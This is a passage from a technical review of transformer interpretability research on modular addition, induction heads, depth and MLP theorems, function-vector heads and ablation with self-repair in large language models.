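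*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often use another method, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of seven o'clock. For 1 and 1, it lies at one o'clock, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 2 on the dial, and both points lie on the same line through the centre, like a straight cut across a pizza. This line identifies the answer.

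The method has trouble with two numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 10 and 4, because the halfway point between them is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can get around this by using several copies of the method that arrange the numbers differently around the dial, so that each copy has trouble with different pairs. The researchers often found several imperfect copies running in parallel.

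Varying the width of the networks and the strength of attention produced sharp switches between two algorithms for modular addition. One of them takes the halfway point between the inputs, which attention can compute by weighting them equally, leaving the non-linear computation to the MLP layer. A researcher who had studied only one setting might have concluded that transformers have one natural way to do modular addition.

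*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the two methods are. In a network that uses the halfway-point method to add numbers modulo 59, the researchers found neurons that respond to a number and to those about four steps away on either side. These neurons sort numbers into approximate groups, and other sets of neurons use other spacings. Combining the groups narrows down the answer, just as a number's remainders after division by 3 and 4 identify it among the numbers from 0 to 11. The researchers found the same pattern in a network that adds angles.

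Both descriptions can be correct, because the networks combine approximate groups in a similar way but calculate the responses of individual neurons differently. The difference matters for predicting the effect of removing or altering a component, since the two networks use their attention and MLP layers differently. Anyone who claims that two models share an algorithm therefore needs to specify how much of the mechanism the models share.

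## What has been proved about depth and MLP layers

Ordinary one-layer models failed at induction in every experiment described so far. Experiments can't show whether a one-layer model with different training would have succeeded, so researchers have also studied the question mathematically. Some theorems are about representation, meaning what a network could compute with the right weights, whether or not training would find them. Others are about training, meaning which weights a particular procedure reaches. These are harder to prove, and the ones below all cover heavily simplified models.

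### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task strictly. For every token in a sequence, the model must output the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the width of the residual stream and $p$ the number of bits used for each number. They prove that a one-layer transformer that solves the task on sequences of length $n$ must satisfy

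$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c$. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed width and a precision that grows only as $\log n$. Doubling the length of the text therefore doubles the size that one layer needs, but adds only a constant number of bits to each number in a two-layer model.

The proof treats the model as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a list of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants the bit at that place in her list. Only Alice can send a message, and she doesn't know Bob's number, so she has to send at least $k$ bits. If she sent fewer, at least two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob couldn't tell them apart.

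Now they build a sequence together. Bob puts a "?" before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

At the final "?", a model that performs induction outputs the token after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

Bob can compute a one-layer model's output on this sequence after one short message from Alice. At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. The weight on a token depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". Alice can therefore average the vectors for her own tokens and send Bob that average and their total weight. Bob adds his own tokens and finishes the calculation. Alice's message takes a fixed multiple of $hmp$ bits. If the model solves the task, the message must contain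 at least $k$ bits, and $k$ is about half of $n$.

The bound still holds when an MLP layer follows the attention layer, because Bob already has the complete vector at the last position and can apply any function to it without more information from Alice. The theorem therefore covers an MLP layer of any size. It also allows any encoding of a single token and its position before attention. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov data*, prove a similar bound for predicting from the last three symbols, and explicitly include layer normalisation and MLP layers. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists another such bound for recognising correctly nested brackets.

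The one-layer models with smeared keys did learn induction, but they don't contradict the theorem, because their keys mix in the preceding token. Each of Alice's keys would therefore depend on one of Bob's tokens, and she couldn't compute her share alone.

The bound describes how size must grow, but it may not rule out a particular model. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer model has 12 heads and a width of 768. At 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is about 147,000, far more than the roughly 4,100 of Alice's bits that fit in a context of 8,192 tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that this model was too small for induction on a three-symbol alphabet. Suitable weights might exist even if training never finds them.

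### Matching longer histories

The basic induction head needs no MLP layer. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each are enough, and that the first can attend by position alone and the second by content alone.

Matching several tokens is harder than matching one. In an order-$k$ Markov source, the next symbol's probabilities depend on the last $k$ symbols, so a model that predicts by counting has to find the earlier places where those $k$ symbols occurred in the same order.

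Rajaraman and colleagues give two ways to do this with attention alone. One uses two layers, with $k$ heads in the first. Each head copies the symbol from a different distance, and the second layer attends to positions where all $k$ symbols match. The other uses one head per layer, and each layer before the last doubles the number of symbols held at each position. The first layer combines each position with the one before it, the second reaches two positions back, and the third reaches four back, so each position then holds eight symbols. A final layer does the matching. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of $k$. The paper gives the count as $\log_2(k+1)$, rounded up, but that would be a single layer for $k=1$, so it seems to leave out the final matching layer.

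With layer normalisation, three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. The construction packs the history into a single vector. It weights the symbols 1, 3, 9 and so on, starting from the most recent, then sums the weights separately for each symbol in the vocabulary. Different histories always produce different vectors. The first layer packs the history that includes the current symbol, and the second packs the history just before it. The third layer compares the first layer's vector at the last position with the second layer's vector at every other position.

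Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which can be larger for the wrong history than for the right one. Suppose the only symbols are a and b, $k$ is 2, and the sequence ends with b then a. The vector to match is (1, 3), where the first entry is for a and the second is for b.

| Most recent symbol | Symbol before it | Vector | Dot product with (1, 3) | Dot product after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
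| a | a | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.32 |
| a | b | (1, 3) | 10 | 1.00 |
| b | a | (3, 1) | 6 | 0.60 |
| b | b | (0, 4) | 12 | 0.95 |

Without normalisation, the head attends most to the history b, b, because its vector is longer. Once every vector has length 1, the correct history gets the highest score. The MLP layers in this construction only select which vector to normalise. Their ReLU changes nothing, because none of its inputs is negative. Layer normalisation is therefore the non-linear part that permits constant depth.

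This complicates the comparison with real attention-only models. Rajaraman and colleagues use "attention-only" for models without MLP layers or layer normalisation, but Elhage and colleagues' models lack only the MLP layers. The three-layer construction doesn't carry over directly to these models either, because their layer normalisation rescales the whole residual stream rather than a selected part of it.

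Constant depth also requires more precise numbers. In the table, the nearest wrong history scores 0.95. To give the correct history 100 times as much attention, the head must multiply the scores by about 90, and the gap between the two scores shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The constant-depth construction needs roughly $\log T + k$ bits per weight for a sequence of length $T$. The attention-only versions need only about $\log T$, but their residual streams must widen with $k$.

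### How an MLP layer saves a head

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces the depth to two layers. It first puts both packing steps in one layer with two heads, then removes one head and uses the MLP layer to calculate the missing vector.

Take the sequence a, b, a with $k=2$. The remaining head packs the two symbols before the current one. In this version their weights are 3 and 9, which gives (9, 3). The MLP layer has to turn this into the vector for the current history, in four steps:

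1. Subtract a threshold such as 5 from both numbers, which gives (4, −2).
2. Apply ReLU, which leaves (4, 0).
3. Normalise to (1, 0). This identifies the oldest symbol as a.
4. Remove that symbol's weight of 9 from the original vector and add 1 for the current a, which gives (1, 3).

The threshold works for any $k$ because the oldest symbol's weight is more than twice the sum of all the other weights. ReLU and layer normalisation are both essential here.

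The constructions trade one resource for another:

| Non-linear parts used, besides softmax | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Width of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $k$ | Grows with $k$ |
| None | Order of $\log k$ | 1 | Grows with $k$ |
| Layer normalisation | 3 | 1 | Independent of $k$ |
| Layer normalisation | 2 | 2 | Independent of $k$ |
| ReLU and layer normalisation | 2 | 1 | Independent of $k$ |

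When the researchers trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on order-three data, its first head attended increasingly to the symbols one, two and three positions back, and to nothing further away. The construction has the same attention pattern, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from an attention pattern whether the trained model's MLP layer performs the steps above.

It is less certain that models without these non-linear parts need the extra layers. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with one head per layer, two layers can't match four or more symbols and three layers can't match six or more. Their proof assumes that every layer before the last attends by position alone. They saw roughly this behaviour in a model trained on order-one data, but Redwood's two-layer language model had first-layer heads that attended to earlier copies of the current token. The proof also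 covers only the last layer's attention pattern, so a model might still make the right prediction in another way.

### Imitating an MLP layer with attention heads

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that attention heads can replace MLP layers altogether. Their construction uses one head for each neuron. It applies exactly to SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU:

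$$\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

They add a constant "bias" token to the text and restrict each new head to attending to the current token and the bias token. If $x$ is the neuron's input, the head gives the current token a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$. The softmax then gives the current token a share of

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \sigma(x)$$

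The head gives the current token a share $\sigma(x)$ of its attention and copies $x$ from it. It copies nothing from the bias token, so its result is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is the SiLU function. For an input of 3, the share is 0.95 and the result is 2.86; for −3, they are 0.05 and −0.14. The head then multiplies this result by the neuron's output weights. A rescaled SiLU also approximates GELU to within about 0.02, and ReLU as closely as desired.

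The query and key weights can enforce the unusual restriction on attention instead, but this requires a wider residual stream and enormous attention scores. Huben and Morris estimate that GPT-2 would need a term of over a billion.

The number of heads is a more basic problem. Each layer of GPT-3 has 96 attention heads, and replacing its MLP layer would take another 49,152. Huben and Morris calculate that GPT-3's MLP layers have twice as many parameters as its attention layers but would need about 500 times as many heads. The converted model would probably also run more slowly, since it replaces large matrix multiplications with many small ones and discards much of what it calculates.

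Huben and Morris hope the conversion will let researchers apply methods for attention heads to MLP layers, and name scale as the main obstacle. But even a single new head is no easier to interpret than the neuron it replaces. Its attention score is the neuron's input with the sign reversed, so explaining where it attends means explaining what activates the neuron. A polysemantic neuron becomes a head that attends to the current token in the same unrelated contexts. Fixing the attention patterns would make the rest of the model linear, as before, but those patterns would now contain the results of every neuron's non-linear step, so a model that can do without MLP layers is not necessarily easy to interpret.

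### What training finds

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies training in a model with an MLP-like layer between two attention layers. The data come from Markov chains in which the next token depends on certain earlier tokens, which need not be adjacent. The first attention layer copies tokens from a fixed window, and the middle layer selects which of them to use. The second attention layer finds earlier positions where the selected tokens match and averages the tokens at those positions.

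The middle layer is not an ordinary MLP layer. It has one trainable number, $c_S$, for each small group $S$ of first-layer heads. Once each head copies a single token, the similarity between two positions is

$$\sum_S c_S^2 \prod_{h \in S} m_h$$

where $m_h$ is 1 if head $h$ copied the same token at both positions and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if every token in the group matches. With three heads and groups of up to two, there are seven groups, including the empty one. Training makes one group dominate.

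The researchers show that training favours the group of tokens with the best balance between how informative its tokens are and how often they recur. This group is not always the full set of tokens that affect the next one, because matching more tokens leaves fewer examples to average. In 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of ten, a given token appears about 100 times, a given pair about 10 times and a given sequence of three about once.

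The theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over all possible data. The researchers train the middle layer first, then the first attention layer, and finally a single number that controls how sharply the second attention layer attends. Each head in the first attention layer starts with a preference for a different position. Because the researchers set the training order, the theorem doesn't show which part would form first in ordinary training. They report similar convergence in experiments that trained all the parts together.

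The training theorem in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only first-order Markov chains. It assumes that the two attention layers are trained in separate stages and that the MLP layer already gives the right output. The MLP layer, which makes the two-layer construction possible for longer histories, is therefore never trained.

### Does a copying head have to appear suddenly?

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, consider only the first half of the induction circuit. Their model has one attention layer with one head and no MLP layer. It receives random tokens and has to output the previous token at each position. The researchers use Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable after a given number of training sequences, instead of following the weights through training. They reduce the pattern to two numbers, one for attention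 spread evenly over the sequence and one for attention to the previous token.

With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying at about 300 sequences in the main example. Both patterns are stable solutions around that point, and the jump happens when copying becomes the better one. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the model first ignores the context, then attends evenly to all of it, and gradually shifts towards copying as the amount of data grows. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched both predictions, although for linear attention the researchers reported only runs that reached the best solution.

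They conclude that a softmax model starts to copy without warning. However, their jump appears across separate networks trained on increasing amounts of data, while the phase change in language models occurs within a single training run. The theory is therefore compatible with the smooth learning that Singh and colleagues saw within single runs once the rest of the circuit was in place, but it doesn't directly explain the phase change.

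Several simplifications limit what these training results, and the earlier mathematical work on Markov chains, can establish about language models:

| Simplification | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | Whether learning would be equally gradual or abrupt with softmax, since the two differ even on the copying task |
| Training one part at a time | In what order the parts would form, and whether they would interfere with one another, if they all learned together |
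| Supervised copying targets | Whether a previous-token head would form in the same way under next-token prediction, which never asks for the previous token |
| A specially designed MLP layer, or one assumed to be correct | Whether an ordinary MLP layer would learn the same function |
| First-layer attention by position alone | How heads that also respond to content develop |
| Random tokens or Markov chains | How induction develops alongside the many other patterns in language |

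## Testing induction heads in large models

The theorems and weight-level analyses cover small or simplified models, but Olsson and colleagues' main hypothesis is about large ones. They propose that large models contain circuits that work in the same way as induction heads in two-layer models, or in a similar way, but match approximately instead of exactly. They also propose that these circuits might carry out most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning with their score, not few-shot accuracy.

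When the current token A resembles an earlier token A\*, an approximate induction head can predict something that resembles B\*, the token that followed A\*. For example, if A\* and B\* are consecutive English words and A is the French for A\*, the head can help predict the French for B\*.

### How strong the 2022 evidence was

The researchers rated their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it:

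| Induction heads contribute | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Each rating reflects the strongest of six arguments. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is rated "medium" based only on the fact that induction heads appear at the same time in training as the in-context learning score improves. The other five arguments gave weaker evidence for that claim or none.

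Another of the six arguments is an extrapolation from small models to large ones. Measurements taken during training look much the same in every model with at least two layers, and the researchers would expect them to show it if the mechanism changed as models grew. They call this argument an analogy and warn that large models often behave very differently from small ones.

The argument depends on the measurements used, because a mechanism that matters for translating from examples might hardly affect the average loss on web text. Such a mechanism could become important in large models without changing any of these results.

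The main alternative explanation in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is still that other combinations of heads also form during the phase change. In models above some size, these could together account for more of the improvement in in-context learning than induction heads do.

### Induction heads that match meanings

To show that approximate matching is plausible, Olsson and colleagues looked for examples in their 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They describe three heads, all of which also copy repeated random tokens:

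| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head, in layer 21, repeats names and whole sentences that appeared earlier. When a text gives the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head, in layer 7, attends to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next. Its attention doesn't always move through those versions in order, because the languages order their words differently.

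To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number labels which of the four combinations the line uses. At each colon, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. If the types were equally common, evenly spread attention would put about 25% there. After "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", so it isn't just matching repeated words.

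Olsson and colleagues suggest two reasons why one head might both copy literally and match meanings. Literal copying could be a special case of a more general algorithm, in the way that copying English text is translating it from English into English. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the token embeddings directly, and match meanings when it reads what earlier layers have computed from them. For example, an earlier layer might give an English word and its French translation similar representations.

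These are three selected heads out of 1,600. They show that an induction head can match more than identical tokens, but not that the model depends on these heads for translation or classification.

### Important heads in a 66-billion-parameter model

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023) studied OPT-66B, which has 64 layers and 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks in question answering, commonsense reasoning and similar areas. For each task, they estimated how sensitive the loss was to each head's output, then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important.

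With five examples in the prompt, average accuracy barely changed until the researchers had removed about 70% of the attention heads. When they used one ranking of the heads for all tasks instead of a separate ranking for each, removing 60% of the heads lowered average accuracy from about 59% to 57%. Accuracy began to fall sharply sooner when they removed MLP layers, after about 20% of the layers with no examples in the prompt and about 10% with examples. On two tasks, removing a single MLP layer could raise or lower accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

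They also scored every head for prefix matching on random tokens. As they removed heads, starting with the least important, the model kept most of its total prefix-matching score through the first 20% of removals, and the score fell steeply only after 40%. The least important heads therefore tended to be poor at prefix matching. Total copying ability fell steadily from the start, so many unimportant heads can copy.

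This is an overlap between two lists of heads, and Bansal and colleagues explicitly do not claim a causal link. Their figures suggest that the model can do the tasks without all of its prefix matching, because accuracy held up far past the point where the prefix-matching score began to fall steeply.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over ordinary English text.

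Their first tasks were artificial. In one, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated two letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. In another, fruit–animal pairs such as "grape shark" had one label and furniture–profession pairs another. For the two-label version, the researchers excluded examples nearly identical to the question, so the model couldn't answer by copying their labels. If the question was "mango shark", the prompt couldn't include "mango monkey".

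The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model and task | Examples | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 10 | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 10 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
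| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 10 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 20 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its accuracy on the repeated-letter task most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing, while removing random heads lowered it by about five points. InternLM2-20B also depended on its induction heads, though less on most tasks.

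For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to a prompt improved accuracy. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for removing random heads. On sentiment classification the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. On every task except hate-speech detection in Llama-3-8B, removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy more with examples than without them, which suggests that the removals did not simply damage the model in general.

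They also kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In a word-pair task, for example, a fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits, and a colon could no longer attend to earlier labels. Blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 65.3%, nearly as much as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it hurt performance slightly more than removing the heads did on most tasks.

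Two 2026 studies also found that removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing random heads. One of them, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested whether models recall a list in order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally followed one list item with the next with probability 0.98. This fell to 0.28 after the researchers removed 50 induction heads, but only to 0.90 after they removed 50 random heads. Removing a single induction head made little difference. List recall is close to the copying that defines an induction head, so this result is weak evidence about more abstract tasks.

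*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) removed prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM, which processes both speech and text. This substantially reduced in-context learning, while removing random heads had little effect. Half of the 50 strongest heads for speech were not among the 50 strongest for text. Removing only those speech-specific heads reduced in-context learning about as much as removing all 50, so a test on written tokens would have missed many of the heads that mattered for speech.

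### Function-vector heads

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation. In 2023 and 2024, two other groups had found that a model's internal activity contains a compact representation of the task its prompt demonstrates, now called a function vector. Some heads carry most of this information. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt scored each head in three steps:

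1. Run the model on correct prompts for a task, such as ten words with their antonyms, and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompts with the head's output replaced by the saved average, and measure how much this favours the correct answer.

If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the saved average and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$, the function-vector score of head $a$ is

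$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A high score means the head's output carries information about the task even when the examples don't. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs. When the researchers added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the network, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost on shuffled prompts.

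An induction head can supply an answer only by copying something like it from the prompt. A function-vector head can help when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because it passes on a representation of the task that later layers can use to produce the answer. For example, if the examples pair countries with their capitals and the question is "Egypt", the model has to get "Cairo" from its weights.

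Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. However, the top heads of one kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some fairly strong function-vector heads.

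They first removed up to 20% of heads by each score and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing function-vector heads did more damage, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads also did more than removing random ones. They then repeated the test while protecting the top 2% of heads of the other kind:

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the in-context learning score |
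|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, with the top function-vector heads protected | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads in models from about 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, with the top induction heads protected | Still a large loss | Smaller than for induction heads, though the gap narrows with size |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues had asked where any change between small and large models would occur. This is such a change, and measuring only loss and prefix matching would not have revealed it.

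In the smallest models, removing heads of either kind had no clear effect on the score beyond that of removing random heads, although removing induction heads lowered it in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained. Protecting the top 2% of heads from removal may contribute to this difference. Pythia-70M has only 48 heads, so this protects about one head, which could be an important induction head. In larger models, the comparison shows that induction heads matter more to the score than function-vector heads do, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it.

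Function-vector heads may also differ from one another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers" in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If some heads favour an answer and others oppose it, removing them together shows only their net effect.

### Do function-vector heads develop from induction heads?

In the Pythia models, many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores. Their induction scores fell later in training as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change.

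They consider two explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall during training. Induction may be a simpler early version of the mechanism, which a head stops using once it has learned something better. That doesn't account for function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. Alternatively, some heads may keep performing both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. This is harder to reconcile with the large loss in accuracy after removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour. Neither explanation shows that a model must learn induction first, because the training records only show the order of events.

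Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training one model with a billion parameters normally and another with a method they call Hapax, which ignores the loss on any token that induction could predict. For example, if "Durs" is followed by "leys" twice in a passage, the model isn't trained to predict the second "leys". Hapax excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

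At step 5,000, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model 13.3%. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens the researchers ignored. By the end of training, the Hapax model had recovered some of the ability, but its accuracy was still about two thirds below normal. It had fewer and weaker induction heads than the normal model.

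The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks whose answers generally have to come from the weights, such as giving a country's capital, with five examples each. Because some of these tasks have few possible answers, the correct one can still appear in the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second test that excluded such examples:

| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Normal model | Hapax model |
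|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model learned these tasks no later than the normal one, and function-vector heads still formed and mattered. This is good evidence that strong copying and the usual phase change aren't necessary for few-shot learning. It doesn't rule out a role for weak induction heads, because the Hapax model had some.

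In the second row, the Hapax model also has an advantage unrelated to understanding the task. Its training discouraged repetition, so it may avoid answers that have already appeared, which helps when the correct answer has not appeared before. Accuracy was low overall, and on word translation the two models scored only 4.3% and 6.1%. The main comparison uses one training run per method, although the researchers report similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

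Feucht and others had also proposed in 2025 that models use separate routes to copy tokens and concepts. Concept heads still developed in the Hapax model, which fits the view that literal copying can weaken without the loss of more abstract abilities.

### Why the studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their disagreement with the 2022 paper to the choice of measure. The Hapax experiment supports this. The normal model's in-context learning score jumped early in training, but the Hapax model's score got worse, even though both learned the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that induction couldn't predict, the normal model's jump disappeared.

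For a model of this size, then, the jump in the score mainly reflects copying, much as Olsson and colleagues proposed. The experiment's design causes part of the Hapax model's poor score, since the model was never trained on many of the tokens used to calculate it. But this problem doesn't affect the missing jump in the normal model.

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, as did Yin and Steinhardt, so a difference in measures can't explain their disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova did not protect function-vector heads from removal, so some of the damage they found may have come from removing heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads. Their attention-blocking experiment doesn't settle this, because a function-vector head may also need to attend to earlier labels to identify the task. Blocking that attention could disable the head even if it never copies a label.

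The two studies also use different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the correct label is normally already in the prompt, so a head can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from the same collection as Şahin and colleagues' tests of answers that aren't in the prompt. Induction heads could be essential when the answer can be copied but unimportant when it isn't in the prompt. Running the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks with function-vector heads protected would help separate the effect of the tasks from that of overlapping heads.

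The studies also removed heads in different ways:

| Study | Which heads | What replaces their output | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | One at a time, small models only | Zeros, with attention patterns fixed | In-context learning score |
| Bansal and colleagues | Up to 90%, least important first | Zeros | Accuracy with 0, 1 or 5 examples |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Top 1% or 3% by prefix matching | Average over ordinary text | Few-shot accuracy |
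| Yin and Steinhardt | Top 1–20% by either score | Average over few-shot tasks | Few-shot accuracy and the score |

An average over few-shot prompts preserves what the head normally does in those prompts, such as signalling that the text consists of questions and answers. An average over ordinary text removes that too, so it may do more damage. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they used zeros or another head's output, so the choice of average probably doesn't explain their main finding. However, they did not test Crosbie and Shutova's models.

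Yin and Steinhardt also offer model size as an explanation, describing the 2022 work as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. That work also included training records for much larger models, but it removed heads only in small ones. The contrast in size therefore applies only to the causal evidence.

How a model was trained can matter as well as its size. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models based on the same 36-layer design, which has 3 billion parameters in its standard version. They trained the first model in the usual way. The second started shallow and grew by duplicating its middle layers, and the third applied one block of eight layers twice. They trained all three on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

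Removing the top-ranked induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one, both in few-shot performance and in loss on late tokens. Function-vector heads remained important. Most of the strong induction heads in the grown model came from heads that were already strong early in training, because duplicating a layer also duplicates its heads. A model's depth and training text therefore do not determine how much it relies on induction heads.

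The looped model also shows why a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. It scored higher than the standard model because its predictions improved more from early to late in a passage, but they were worse than the standard model's at both points.

### Self-repair

Most of these experiments assume that removing a head reveals how much it normally contributes. This assumption can fail because of self-repair, in which later heads or MLP layers change their outputs in response and partly make up for the missing head.

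Suppose a head normally adds 4 to the logit of the correct token. A researcher removes it and runs the rest of the model, and the logit falls by only 1. Later components must have added 3 that they didn't add before:

$$\text{repair} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{total effect of removal} = 4 - 1 = 3$$

The effect of removal alone makes the head seem only a quarter as important as its direct contribution does. The subtraction can mislead in the other direction if later layers normally build on the head's output, because removing the head then also removes what those layers add, which can hide repair elsewhere. This matters for a head like the translation head, whose output later layers probably process further.

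Some repair comes from layer normalisation and needs no backup component. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so if removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 8, every other contribution becomes 25% larger. Contributions that favour the same token as the removed head then compensate for some of the loss.

Redundancy and self-repair can both allow a model to succeed after some heads are removed, but with redundancy the remaining heads behave exactly as before. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check whether the remaining components changed their outputs, as well as whether the model still succeeds.

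*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced GPT-2 Medium's gain from repetition by only 4.7%, and GPT-2 Large's by only 3.6%. The researchers call these the extreme cases of compensation. But five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, so other induction heads that were active all along could also explain the result. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 heads in which induction heads were concentrated eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing an equal number of the remaining heads eliminated 2.9%. The heads outside the group couldn't replace it, but the group contains 43% of the model's heads, so the experiment does little to identify which of them produce the gain.

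Heads can also depend on one another, which has the opposite effect on the figures. Take a model whose gain from repetition is 100, and remove two groups of heads separately and then together:

| Relationship between the groups | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Each can replace the other | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Both are necessary | 100 | 100 | 100 |

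The separate losses add up to the joint loss only in the first case. In the four models where the five strongest heads mattered by themselves, the researchers found a pattern like the third case. The loss from removing those five plus the loss from removing the rest of their group was well over the loss from removing the whole group.

A high induction score is not enough to tell how much a model depends on that head. In *Reading Without a Reader*, the strongest head in each of eight small models had a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. The correlation between this score and the model's gain from context was 0.57, which was not statistically significant with only eight models.

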